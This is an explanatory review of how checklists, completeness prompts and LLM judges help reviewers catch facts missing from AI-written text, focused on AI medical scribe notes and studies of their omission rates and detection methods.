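# Checklists, structured reading and completeness prompts for catching what AI output leaves out

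## What an omission is and how a list changes the reviewer's task

A document can fail its reader by containing errors or by leaving out something the reader needs. Reviewers in software engineering, aviation, surgery and scientific publishing have long used checklists, forms and assigned roles to look for omissions. People now apply the same methods to AI-written text, such as summaries of meetings, medical consultations and legal files. This text tends to read smoothly even when it is incomplete, so the prose gives little sign that something is missing.

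This invented case contains both kinds of error. A patient tells her doctor that she has had a cough for three weeks and that penicillin once gave her hives. The doctor prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic from a different family, twice a day for seven days, and asks her to come back if she becomes short of breath. An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for a clinician to sign, produces this note: "Cough for three weeks. Doxycycline once a day for seven days. Return if short of breath."

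"Once a day" is a commission, meaning content in the output that is false, altered or unsupported by the source. The missing penicillin reaction is an omission, meaning content that the source or the task required and the output lacks. A summary is supposed to leave things out, and if the patient had also talked about her holiday, nobody would want that in the note. Whether an absence counts as an omission therefore depends on what the note is for, and two competent reviewers can disagree about it. The same fact can also produce either kind of error. If the note had contained "no known allergies", the error would have been a commission, and probably an easier one to catch, because the reviewer would have had a phrase to doubt.

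To look for commissions, the reviewer finds support in the source for each statement in the note, so a three-sentence note needs three look-ups. To look for omissions, the reviewer works from the source to the note, deciding whether the note needed each fact in the consultation and then checking whether it is there. The source is usually far longer than the note, and a busy clinician may have only the memory of a conversation to go by. In ad hoc reading, which is reviewing with no guidance on what to look for or how, most people read the note from top to bottom. Reading this way prompts them to check each statement but gives them no cue to think of something missing, such as penicillin.

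### Why an absence is hard to notice

Psychologists have studied a related difficulty, the feature-positive effect, since the 1960s. People and other animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence. Jenkins and Sainsbury first saw this in pigeons, which learned faster when the presence of a stimulus predicted a reward than when its absence did.

The classic demonstration in humans is a 1980 experiment by Newman and colleagues, which Eric Rassin describes in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (2023). Participants saw a series of cards, each with four symbols, such as a triangle, a square or a circle. They guessed whether each card was "good" and learned after each guess whether they were right. For some participants the good cards were those with a triangle, and for others they were those without one. People needed 17.8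 trials on average to find the rule when it depended on the triangle's presence, and 62.9 when it depended on its absence.

Rassin's one possible explanation of the effect is that noticing what is present takes only recognition, while noticing what is absent takes recall, which is more demanding. When a triangle is on the card, the participant has only four candidates to consider. When it is missing, it is one of countless things that might have been there, and the participant has to remember symbols from earlier cards to think of it. Rassin adds that nobody has tested this or the rival explanations.

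The effect is not always so large. Rassin gave 82 undergraduates a ten-page test. Each page showed ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat, and the students had to work out what predicted the cat. On five pages it was the presence of a symbol, and on the other five it was the absence of one. On average, the students solved 2.93 of the presence pages and 2.52 of the absence pages, and a fifth of them did better on the absence pages. The effect may be smaller than in the card experiment partly because all ten groups were on the page together, so students could compare them by eye and had less to remember. The recall explanation would predict this, but Rassin did not test it.

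An older result he cites is closer to the reviewer's problem. In a 1982 study by Richardson and Massel, the same people learned both kinds of rule, needing 39 trials when the rule depended on a present feature and 59 when it depended on an absent one. The gap disappeared when participants first learned that the presence of a symbol mattered and then had to learn that the absence of the same symbol did, presumably because they already knew which symbol to watch. These experiments tested rule learning, so they offer only an analogy to proofreading a summary. The analogy suggests that people can see well enough that a named thing is missing, and that the hard part is thinking of it.

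### How a list replaces recall

A checklist is a fixed list of items, each of which the user must confirm, answer or perform. If "allergies and drug reactions" is on the list, the reviewer of the penicillin note doesn't have to think of allergies, because the person who wrote the list already did that when writing it. The reviewer only has to do a presence check, which means answering a closed question about whether one named item is in the output.

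Some aids leave more of the recalling to the reviewer. A completeness prompt is an instruction to look for missing content. An open prompt names no items ("is anything missing?"), so the reviewer still has to think of them, although the instruction may at least make the reviewer try. A closed prompt names the items and works much like a short checklist. The remaining methods differ mostly in who does the recalling, and when:

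- A generic checklist serves every output of one type. For consultation notes it would include allergies, current medicines and follow-up, and it would catch the penicillin reaction. It could not include a fact peculiar to one patient, for example that she will be abroad when her blood test is due.
- A source-derived list holds the facts that one particular source establishes, and someone makes it before reading the output. The trip abroad could be on it. The price is a close reading of the source for every document, which is much of the work that the summary was supposed to save.
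- In perspective-based reading the reviewer takes an assigned role, such as tester or user, builds something from the document and notes what information is lacking. A reviewer in the role of pharmacist might try to fill in a dispensing record from the note and get stuck at the line for allergies. This only works if the role is one that needs the missing fact. Software engineers usually compare it with checklist-based reading, in which the reviewer answers a list of questions about the document while going through it.
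- A required-element template is a form with fixed headings or fields, so that a missing element shows as a blank. It acts on the writer as well as the reviewer. It also has a failure of its own: an AI scribe that writes "none" in the allergy field has turned an omission into a commission.

To test whether these methods help, experimenters have to know what is missing, and the simplest way is to remove it themselves. A seeded error is an error or omission that experimenters plant to count how often reviewers find it. The detection rate is the share of real errors, or of outputs containing one, that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free outputs that a reviewer flags. The detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who calls every output incomplete will never miss an omission.

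### What happens to the items a list leaves out

No generic list is complete, so much depends on how reviewers handle what it leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the best-known experiment on this question, which they first published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that will not start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch would cause. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

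Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39% under starting system, ignition and mischief combined. A group of 29 students saw a tree without those three branches. If they had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14.0% there. They assigned most of the difference to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Another group, of 26, saw a tree without branches for battery, fuel or engine. They put 22.7% under "other", when including the missing causes would have brought it to 61.1%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a cut-down tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start.

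Expertise helped less than one might hope. The experimenters repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the 16 whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have put 44.1% under "other", but they put only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. The figures can also be read slightly more favorably, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported two experiments with a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

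Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook missing causes. The causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust a credible-looking diagram to be complete. The main reason was that the causes did not come to mind. Uncertainty about categories contributed, and credibility played no part. If that is right, adding "this list may be incomplete" to the foot of a checklist will probably do little, because people don't miss causes through trusting the list too much. Students in the car experiment still overlooked missing causes despite a warning.

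A randomised experiment on medical diagnosis comes closer to the task of finding a particular missing item than the fault-tree studies, which measured estimates. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with shortness of breath. For each patient, the students chose among 30 diagnostic tests, read the results and entered a diagnosis. Thirty students did only that. Another 31 were also prompted to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The other 29 had the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses.

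The list came in two versions. Each included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients and left it out for the other three, so every student in this group worked on both kinds of case. The researchers had told the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| Condition | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Time per case (min:s) | Confidence (10 to 100) |
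|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no list | 49% | not recorded | 2:59 | 59 |
| Open prompt | 53% | 69% | 3:28 | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 3:52 | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 4:20 | 68 |

The list helped students a lot, but only when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, their scores fell by six points, but this could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that an incomplete list made them worse. The open prompt's four-point gain could also be due to chance. It is more worrying that, on the cases their list failed to cover, students were about nine points more confident than students with no list, a statistically significant difference, but got no more answers right. They also spent the longest on these cases.

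The table shows that even when the list included the right diagnosis, students wrote it down in only about 89% of cases. Some who wrote it down then settled on a different one, and a quarter of the final diagnoses in these cases were wrong.

Simple averaging suggests that even a rather poor list would help. By this estimate, a list covering half of the cases would lead to 59% correct diagnoses, and one covering about a fifth would match having no list. But the participants were students diagnosing textbook cases, and Kämmer and colleagues warn against assuming the same for experienced doctors or unusual patients. In *Diagnostic Errors* (2022), a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, the group with diagnosis checklists made somewhat fewer errors than the group without, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.56).

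### Coverage, execution and judgement

A list catches an omission only if the missing item is on the list (coverage), the reviewer actually checks for it (execution), and the reviewer correctly judges that it is missing (judgement). A simple model combines these with the reviewer's unaided chance of spotting an omission that is not on the list. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions.

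chance of catching an omission = c·e·j + (1 − c)·u

Here c is the share of omissions that the list covers, e is the share of listed items that the reviewer checks, j is the chance that a check gives the right answer, and u is the chance that the reviewer notices an omission not on the list. In the model, an omission counts as missed if the reviewer ticks its item without looking.

Suppose a reviewer with no list catches 0.30 of omissions. With a list, let c = 0.8, e = 0.7 and j = 0.9, and let u = 0.25, slightly below 0.30, in case the list draws attention away from items not on it. The listed items contribute 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50 and the unlisted ones 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, for a total of 0.55, nearly double the catch without a list. If the list becomes routine and the reviewer really checks only three items in ten and ticks the rest, e falls to 0.3. With everything else unchanged, the total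 falls to 0.27, which is worse than having no list. The list breaks even when e is about 0.35.

Making the list longer does not fix this. With perfect coverage and e still at 0.3, the result is again 0.27, and people may well tick faster through a longer list. The model also leaves out time and false alarms, which count against a list that catches only slightly more than ordinary reading.

Of these quantities, e is the most likely to look better in a short experiment than in daily practice. The Berlin students were paid volunteers who used their list for six patients in a session of about an hour. A clinician who signs AI-written notes all day, every day, has far more reason to tick items without looking.

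## Doctors signing AI-written notes

A clinician who uses an AI scribe switches it on at the start of a consultation and talks to the patient as usual. The software records and transcribes the conversation, and a language model writes a note from the transcript. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, cites a comparison in which a first draft took about a minute for a 15-minute encounter. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the medical record. Colleagues who treat the patient later will rely on the note, and most won't have heard the conversation.

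The clinician may have no transcript to check the draft against. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared six products. All of them produced transcripts, but repeated or missing words could make some transcripts slow to consult. Some health services also want the data deleted soon afterwards. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, quotes NHS Scotland guidance that calls for automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data, and Manitoba guidance that sets retention at 30 days.

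Even with a transcript, a full comparison takes time. At an ordinary speaking pace, 15 minutes of conversation is roughly 2,000 words, which take about eight minutes to read. *For the record* reports a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations, so adding a read of the whole transcript would nearly triple the time. Many clinicians presumably rely on memory instead, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

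### How often the notes leave something out

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe for two months. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to assess some of the notes it drafted for them, usually on the day of the visit. One of the four questions was whether the draft left out information they would have included if writing without AI. They answered yes for 64 of 356 drafts (18%). They reported invented information in 11.5% of drafts, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%.

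Most of the omissions were minor. The physicians rated 28 of the 64 at 1 on a risk scale from 0 to 5, and only seven at 4 or 5. One omission with the top rating was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed with the patient.

The question about missing information is an open completeness prompt. Every physician received it, so the pilot can't show whether it helped them notice more. The pilot also counted only the omissions they noticed. A physician who had forgotten about a penicillin reaction by the afternoon would have rated the note complete, so 18% is probably an underestimate.

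In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight scripted, acted consultations to seven commercial scribes. They checked each note against a human-validated transcript rather than a doctor's memory, and counted any clinical detail in the conversation but not in the note as an omission. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, with a median of one to six per consultation, depending on the product. Typical omissions were family history, smoking habits and medication details.

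Four doctors rated how serious the errors were. 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more out of 5, compared with 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of inaccurate ones. Because omissions were more common, they still accounted for 60% of the errors that scored 4 or more.

The largest of these counts comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or specially written consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model then searched each note twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on to two AI models from different developers. These models had instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend the note at all, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one error in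 31.3% of the notes and at least one omission in 15.4%.

The authors work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They used none of the company's products in the study, and they published their prompts and findings.

The 15.4% is close to the 18% from the Davis pilot, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies counted so differently. They differ widely in the proportion of errors that were omissions, which was 23.1% among the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed and 83.8% in Draper and colleagues' study. The AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. An omission is harder to confirm because the reviewer also has to judge whether the note needed the fact.

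Where a fact appears matters too. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that the reviewers had rejected, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for a drug reaction under "Allergies" might well count it as missing even if it appears halfway through the patient's history.

### How the instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewers. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and had the stricter of the two models judge them again. They changed only the instruction and kept the transcripts and settings the same.

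The model's original instruction was to reject any proposed error that was clinically immaterial, and to reject when in doubt. Under the new instruction, the model judged whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of proposed errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
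|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone | Reject if at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model alone | Reject if at all defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak | Reject if at all defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The choice of model mattered, but much less than the instruction. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more. Neither result is the true error rate, because there is no agreed standard for what belongs in a note.

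Two clinicians, one of them an author, gave some support to the lenient standard. The items they judged without knowing the panel's verdict included 13 that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they considered all 13 real errors. This is weak evidence, since between them they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw and may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

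The experiment tested AI models, and doctors may be less sensitive to wording. But a doctor told only to check the note also has to choose a standard to check it against. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A checklist item such as "Are the allergies there?" leaves less room for such disagreement than "Is the note complete?"

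### What doctors catch without help

None of these counts measures how many errors doctors would catch before signing. Joshua Biro and colleagues came closer to measuring this by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and did about as badly with objective errors.

That result is a little surprising, because research on noticing absences suggests that omissions are harder to catch. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) state this flatly in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, and *For the record* makes a similar but more cautious point. But Kahl and colleagues did not test the claim. Ten physicians tested a tool that summarised patients' earlier notes, and commented on 147 of its summaries. They mentioned missing information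 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. In one case, the summary failed to mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes did. The doctors did spot some omissions when testing the tool, but without a count of all the errors in the summaries, their comments can't show whether omissions are harder to find than invented or wrong information.

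One explanation for Biro and colleagues' result is that many of the physicians did not compare the drafts closely with the patient's record. If so, their main problem was failing to carry out the check, and a checklist would help only if it made them do so. Replies to messages also differ from consultation notes, because the doctor signing a note took part in the conversation and remembers some of it.

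Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites research on notes made with speech recognition, in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often wrong words that look odd, unlike a missing fact in a fluent summary.

Doctors also differ greatly in how much they edit. In the Davis pilot, physicians signed 14.9% of 960 notes without changing a word, according to figures from the scribe's vendor. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Doctors may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to change, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. The editing figures also don't show whether a doctor added a missing allergy or just reworded a phrase.

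Doctors' own accounts vary as well. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey, covered 141 British general practitioners who used these tools. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of their documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

### What official guidance tells doctors to check

Regulators rely heavily on the doctor's review. Fox and colleagues cite July 2026 guidance from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, which says that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The clinician's review justifies that status. NHS England also expects organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate. The experiment with the two instructions showed that the same notes can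 yield very different rates.

Atiku analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. Those 13 agree most clearly that clinicians must check the notes. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner requires them to review notes for accuracy before the notes enter the record, and wants the software to flag unreviewed content. In its broader guidance on generative AI, Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" the content.

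Some documents name specific kinds of error. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns that AI scribes can fabricate a diagnosis, omit or add treatment steps, and confuse "medication" with "mediation". Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warns that "does" can become "does not" in a note. These warnings may make doctors more alert, but to notice a missing treatment step, a doctor still has to remember which steps the patient agreed to.

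None of the passages Atiku quotes lists elements, such as allergies or follow-up, that the doctor should look for in every note, or specifies whether to compare the note with memory, the transcript or the recording. Few of the documents directly about scribes indicate how long a careful review should take. For omissions, then, the guidance is at best an open completeness prompt. Atiku was the only coder and excluded bodies that advise doctors but don't regulate them, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, whose advice may be more specific.

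Researchers have offered more concrete suggestions. Draper and colleagues advise doctors to check for missing psychosocial details and medications. Fox and colleagues propose five questions:

- Do the allergies, medicines and doses match what the doctor and patient said?
- Does the note record an examination that could not have taken place, for example during a telephone call?
- Did anyone establish the patient's name and sex?
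- Does the note include the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient?
- Does the note record a test or prescription as done when the doctor only proposed it?

Only the first and fourth questions are likely to reveal an omission. The fourth may be useful for only some products, because all 53 findings in the group of missing diagnoses came from a single scribe. None of the five questions covers another group of 16 findings, about missing advice on sick notes and time off work. The two sets of advice overlap mainly on medication, so a hospital would probably have to check its own scribe's notes before it could write a list with good coverage.

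### Experiments with prompts and other review aids

No published trial appears to have compared how much doctors catch when reviewing AI-written notes with and without a checklist. Fox and colleagues did not test their five questions on doctors, and they say that what signing clinicians catch still needs to be studied.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that research on how people check AI output is scarce outside medicine too. In their May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. One common method was to compare the output with other material online. This can expose a false statement, but it reveals an omission only if the other source includes the missing fact and the reader notices the difference.

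The closest experiment is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Microsoft. Work at Microsoft has also covered "provocations", short prompts that encourage people to think critically about AI output. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with AI help. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, three groups had to answer short questions about the plan. One had to identify its unstated assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both. A control group had no questions.

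The questions about assumptions did the most to reduce overreliance (the tendency to accept flawed AI output), and they did not increase mental effort. Combining the two sets of questions seemed to bring no benefit and may have been harmful, so adding more questions to a review form may not improve it.

The experiment shows that a written question can change how people review AI output, but not that a list of required facts would help a doctor find the ones missing from a note. Asking about an unstated assumption is somewhat like asking what is missing, because the assumption isn't on the page either. But the prompts were open, the participants were not checking a summary against a source, and the main outcome was overreliance rather than the number of omissions found.

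Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions worked better. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often found the most effective measures against overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a review aid works.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that lets users click on a sentence in an AI summary to open the original note at the passage that best matches it. In trials with 46 medical students and doctors, the tool scored 86 out of 100 for usability. The study did not measure whether users caught more errors, and two of the three authors work at Abstractive Health, a company in this field. The tool should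 make it faster to check what the summary says, but users have no sentence to click on for a fact the summary leaves out.

The Davis pilot gives a hint of how readily doctors would complete a review form in practice. Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 physicians to assess 20 drafts using a form that took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in. Despite regular reminders, the physicians assessed 356 of the 620 drafts, or 57%. They were volunteers and early adopters, so other doctors might assess fewer. But the form was extra work for a study, and a hospital could get more doctors to complete a checklist by requiring it before they sign.

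Requiring the form would not ensure that doctors read the note carefully. Delegates at an MHRA workshop cited by Fox and colleagues warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. A useful trial would therefore have to follow the same doctors for months and keep planting omissions after the checklist had become routine.

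## Language models checking AI-written notes for missing facts

A second language model, which researchers call a judge, could do some of the checking that busy doctors skip. It receives the consultation transcript and the note, and decides whether the note is faulty. This costs as little as half a cent per note and doesn't rely on anyone's memory of the conversation.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. Their commercial interest is more direct here than in the companion paper, their census of three scribes, because one of the judges they tested comes from their company's evaluation product and they designed one of the two methods that worked. They published their prompts and most of the judges' verdicts.

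### Planting the omissions

To count the omissions a judge misses, researchers need notes with known gaps. Fox and colleagues first considered the notes clinicians had written for two public collections of practice consultations. An automated audit compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging about 11 per note in the first collection and 7 in the second. In the first collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts.

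The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. For each consultation, a model that had not seen any note listed the facts that the conversation established, and other models audited the list. The researchers then had the note repaired until it matched the list. They used this as the clean note and removed one fact from it to make a flawed version.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A note might mention a penicillin reaction under "Allergies" and again in the plan, as the reason for choosing doxycycline. A panel of models rejected 55 of the researchers' 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

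The final test set contained 293 omissions across 112 consultations. Of these, 150 left no trace of the fact in the note, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left the fact stated in full elsewhere in the note. Another 202 notes had added or altered content, so that the researchers could compare omissions with errors of commission.

### What the judges noticed

The main measure was paired discrimination, in which the judge scores the flawed note and its clean version separately. A pair counts as 1 if the flawed note gets the lower score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%, so it averaged about 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63/2).

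Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for a language model judge, covering every combination of three choices. The judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also looked for important omissions. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off.

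The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where the simplest judge was exactly at chance.

A hospital would have no clean twin to compare with, so it would need to know how often a judge flags single notes. These are the results for the four designs that asked once:

| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
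|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the transcript | Yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support in the transcript | Score, 0 to 10 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness | Score, 0 to 10 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The request to look for missing content is an open completeness prompt. When the judge model answered yes or no, the prompt quadrupled the detection rate, but false alarms rose almost as steeply, so it had mostly made the model more likely to flag any note, whether or not the note had left something out.

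Fox and colleagues gave a language model judge 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. All the errors were wrong statements; none were omissions. Adding completeness to the judge's instructions still raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of correct texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%.

One change of wording helped a little. The company's own judge had an instruction to ignore omissions, and it flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. Deleting that instruction didn't raise detection (13.1%). When the researchers also told the judge to report any significant missing finding, diagnosis, medication, allergy, safety advice or warning sign, detection rose, but only to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions. The added instruction may have helped because it names kinds of content,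 which makes it more like a closed prompt.

### Giving the judge a list

Fox and colleagues next tested judges that broke the task into parts. One scored several general qualities of the note separately and did about as badly on omissions as the others (0.568). Another generated a checklist of about 25 questions from each transcript and answered them, scoring 0.647, barely better than the best of the eight designs. A third extracted about 62 facts from the transcript and checked the note for each. Its coverage score, the share of those facts it found in the note, reached 0.817.

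Both lists, in their original form, raised too many false alarms to be useful for flagging omissions. The 25-question judge flagged 50.9% of clean notes. The 62-fact judge flagged 98.7% because it flagged any note that did not fully cover the list, and no sensible note includes every detail of a conversation. With thresholds that kept false alarms to about 10%, the 25-question judge caught 16.0% of the notes with an omission and the 62-fact judge caught 20.9%.

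A longer list seems to help only up to a point. On a subset of the same notes, a method that checked about 39 facts scored 0.786, close to the 0.801 of the 62-fact method.

How the judge used the list mattered more. On that subset, an ordinary judge scored 0.570. With a list of about 38 facts in its instructions, but still giving one overall score, it reached 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised the score to 0.786. By this comparison, having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and judging each fact separately accounts for the rest, though the 0.634 comes from a single run. In the terms of the earlier model, a list improves coverage, but most of its value depends on execution.

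Time to reason also helped, but less. It raised the ordinary judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670. With both time to reason and the list, the judge scored 0.699.

### Two methods that kept false alarms low

The first working method is a pipeline, in which several models each do one step:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
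2. Another model drops duplicates and unsupported facts, which leaves about 38, and grades each one as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge does a presence check for each fact, deciding whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model looks again at the facts that the judge considered absent.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and it names the fact.

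The rule in the last step catches more omissions than flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts. With false alarms at 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging by share caught 7.6% from the same verdicts. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. Restricting the rule to critical facts limits false alarms. When it included supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the system flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

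The second method came from an automatic search, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One of the winning prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. At first it did no better than an ordinary judge, because the researchers had not allowed the judge any reasoning to work through those steps. It worked once they turned reasoning on. Unlike the pipeline, the judge does both steps in one call, with the note already in its input, and returns only a score. Clean notes nearly always scored 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

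On the full test set, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The single prompt caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both did better on omissions graded critical, of which the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%.

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an omission, which is close to the rate in the census by Fox and colleagues. At the rates from the test set, each method would give these results:

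| Method | Omissions caught, of 150 | Clean notes flagged, of 850 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question about support and completeness (yes or no) | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Pipeline | 37 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | 55 | 53 | 51% |

The open question catches the most omissions, but a doctor would soon learn to ignore it. For the 1,000 notes, the pipeline would cost about $450 and the single prompt about $46.

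With either method, the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete. The pipeline would leave 940 notes unflagged, and 113 of them (12%) would have an omission, compared with 15% of notes without any check.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting commissions (added or altered content), because an invented statement doesn't make any fact on the list go missing. Its paired score on these errors was only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so a clinic that used the pipeline would need a separate check for them.

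### How far the results carry over

Both methods did poorly when a fact missing from one part of the note still appeared in another. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each part of the note separately, but they have not tried this.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. The researchers ran both methods on 87 notes from the census with an omission confirmed by the panel and 174 with no confirmed error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions, because the panel had applied a strict standard and the real notes were less complete than the test notes. The pipeline marked an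 average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note.

With a lower threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. These figures are probably slightly too good, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes. Before they adjusted it, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes from its own product. The researchers did not adjust the pipeline's rule for real notes. In 34 of the 45 notes with a confirmed omission that the pipeline flagged, it named the missing fact that the panel had confirmed, according to a rough comparison of wording.

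The choice of model makes a large difference. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked once for a score on support and completeness, Gemini flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the first model. When any score below 10 counted as a flag, Gemini flagged 44.9% of the notes with an omission and 9.6% of the clean ones. Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's reasoning, which could not be switched off completely.

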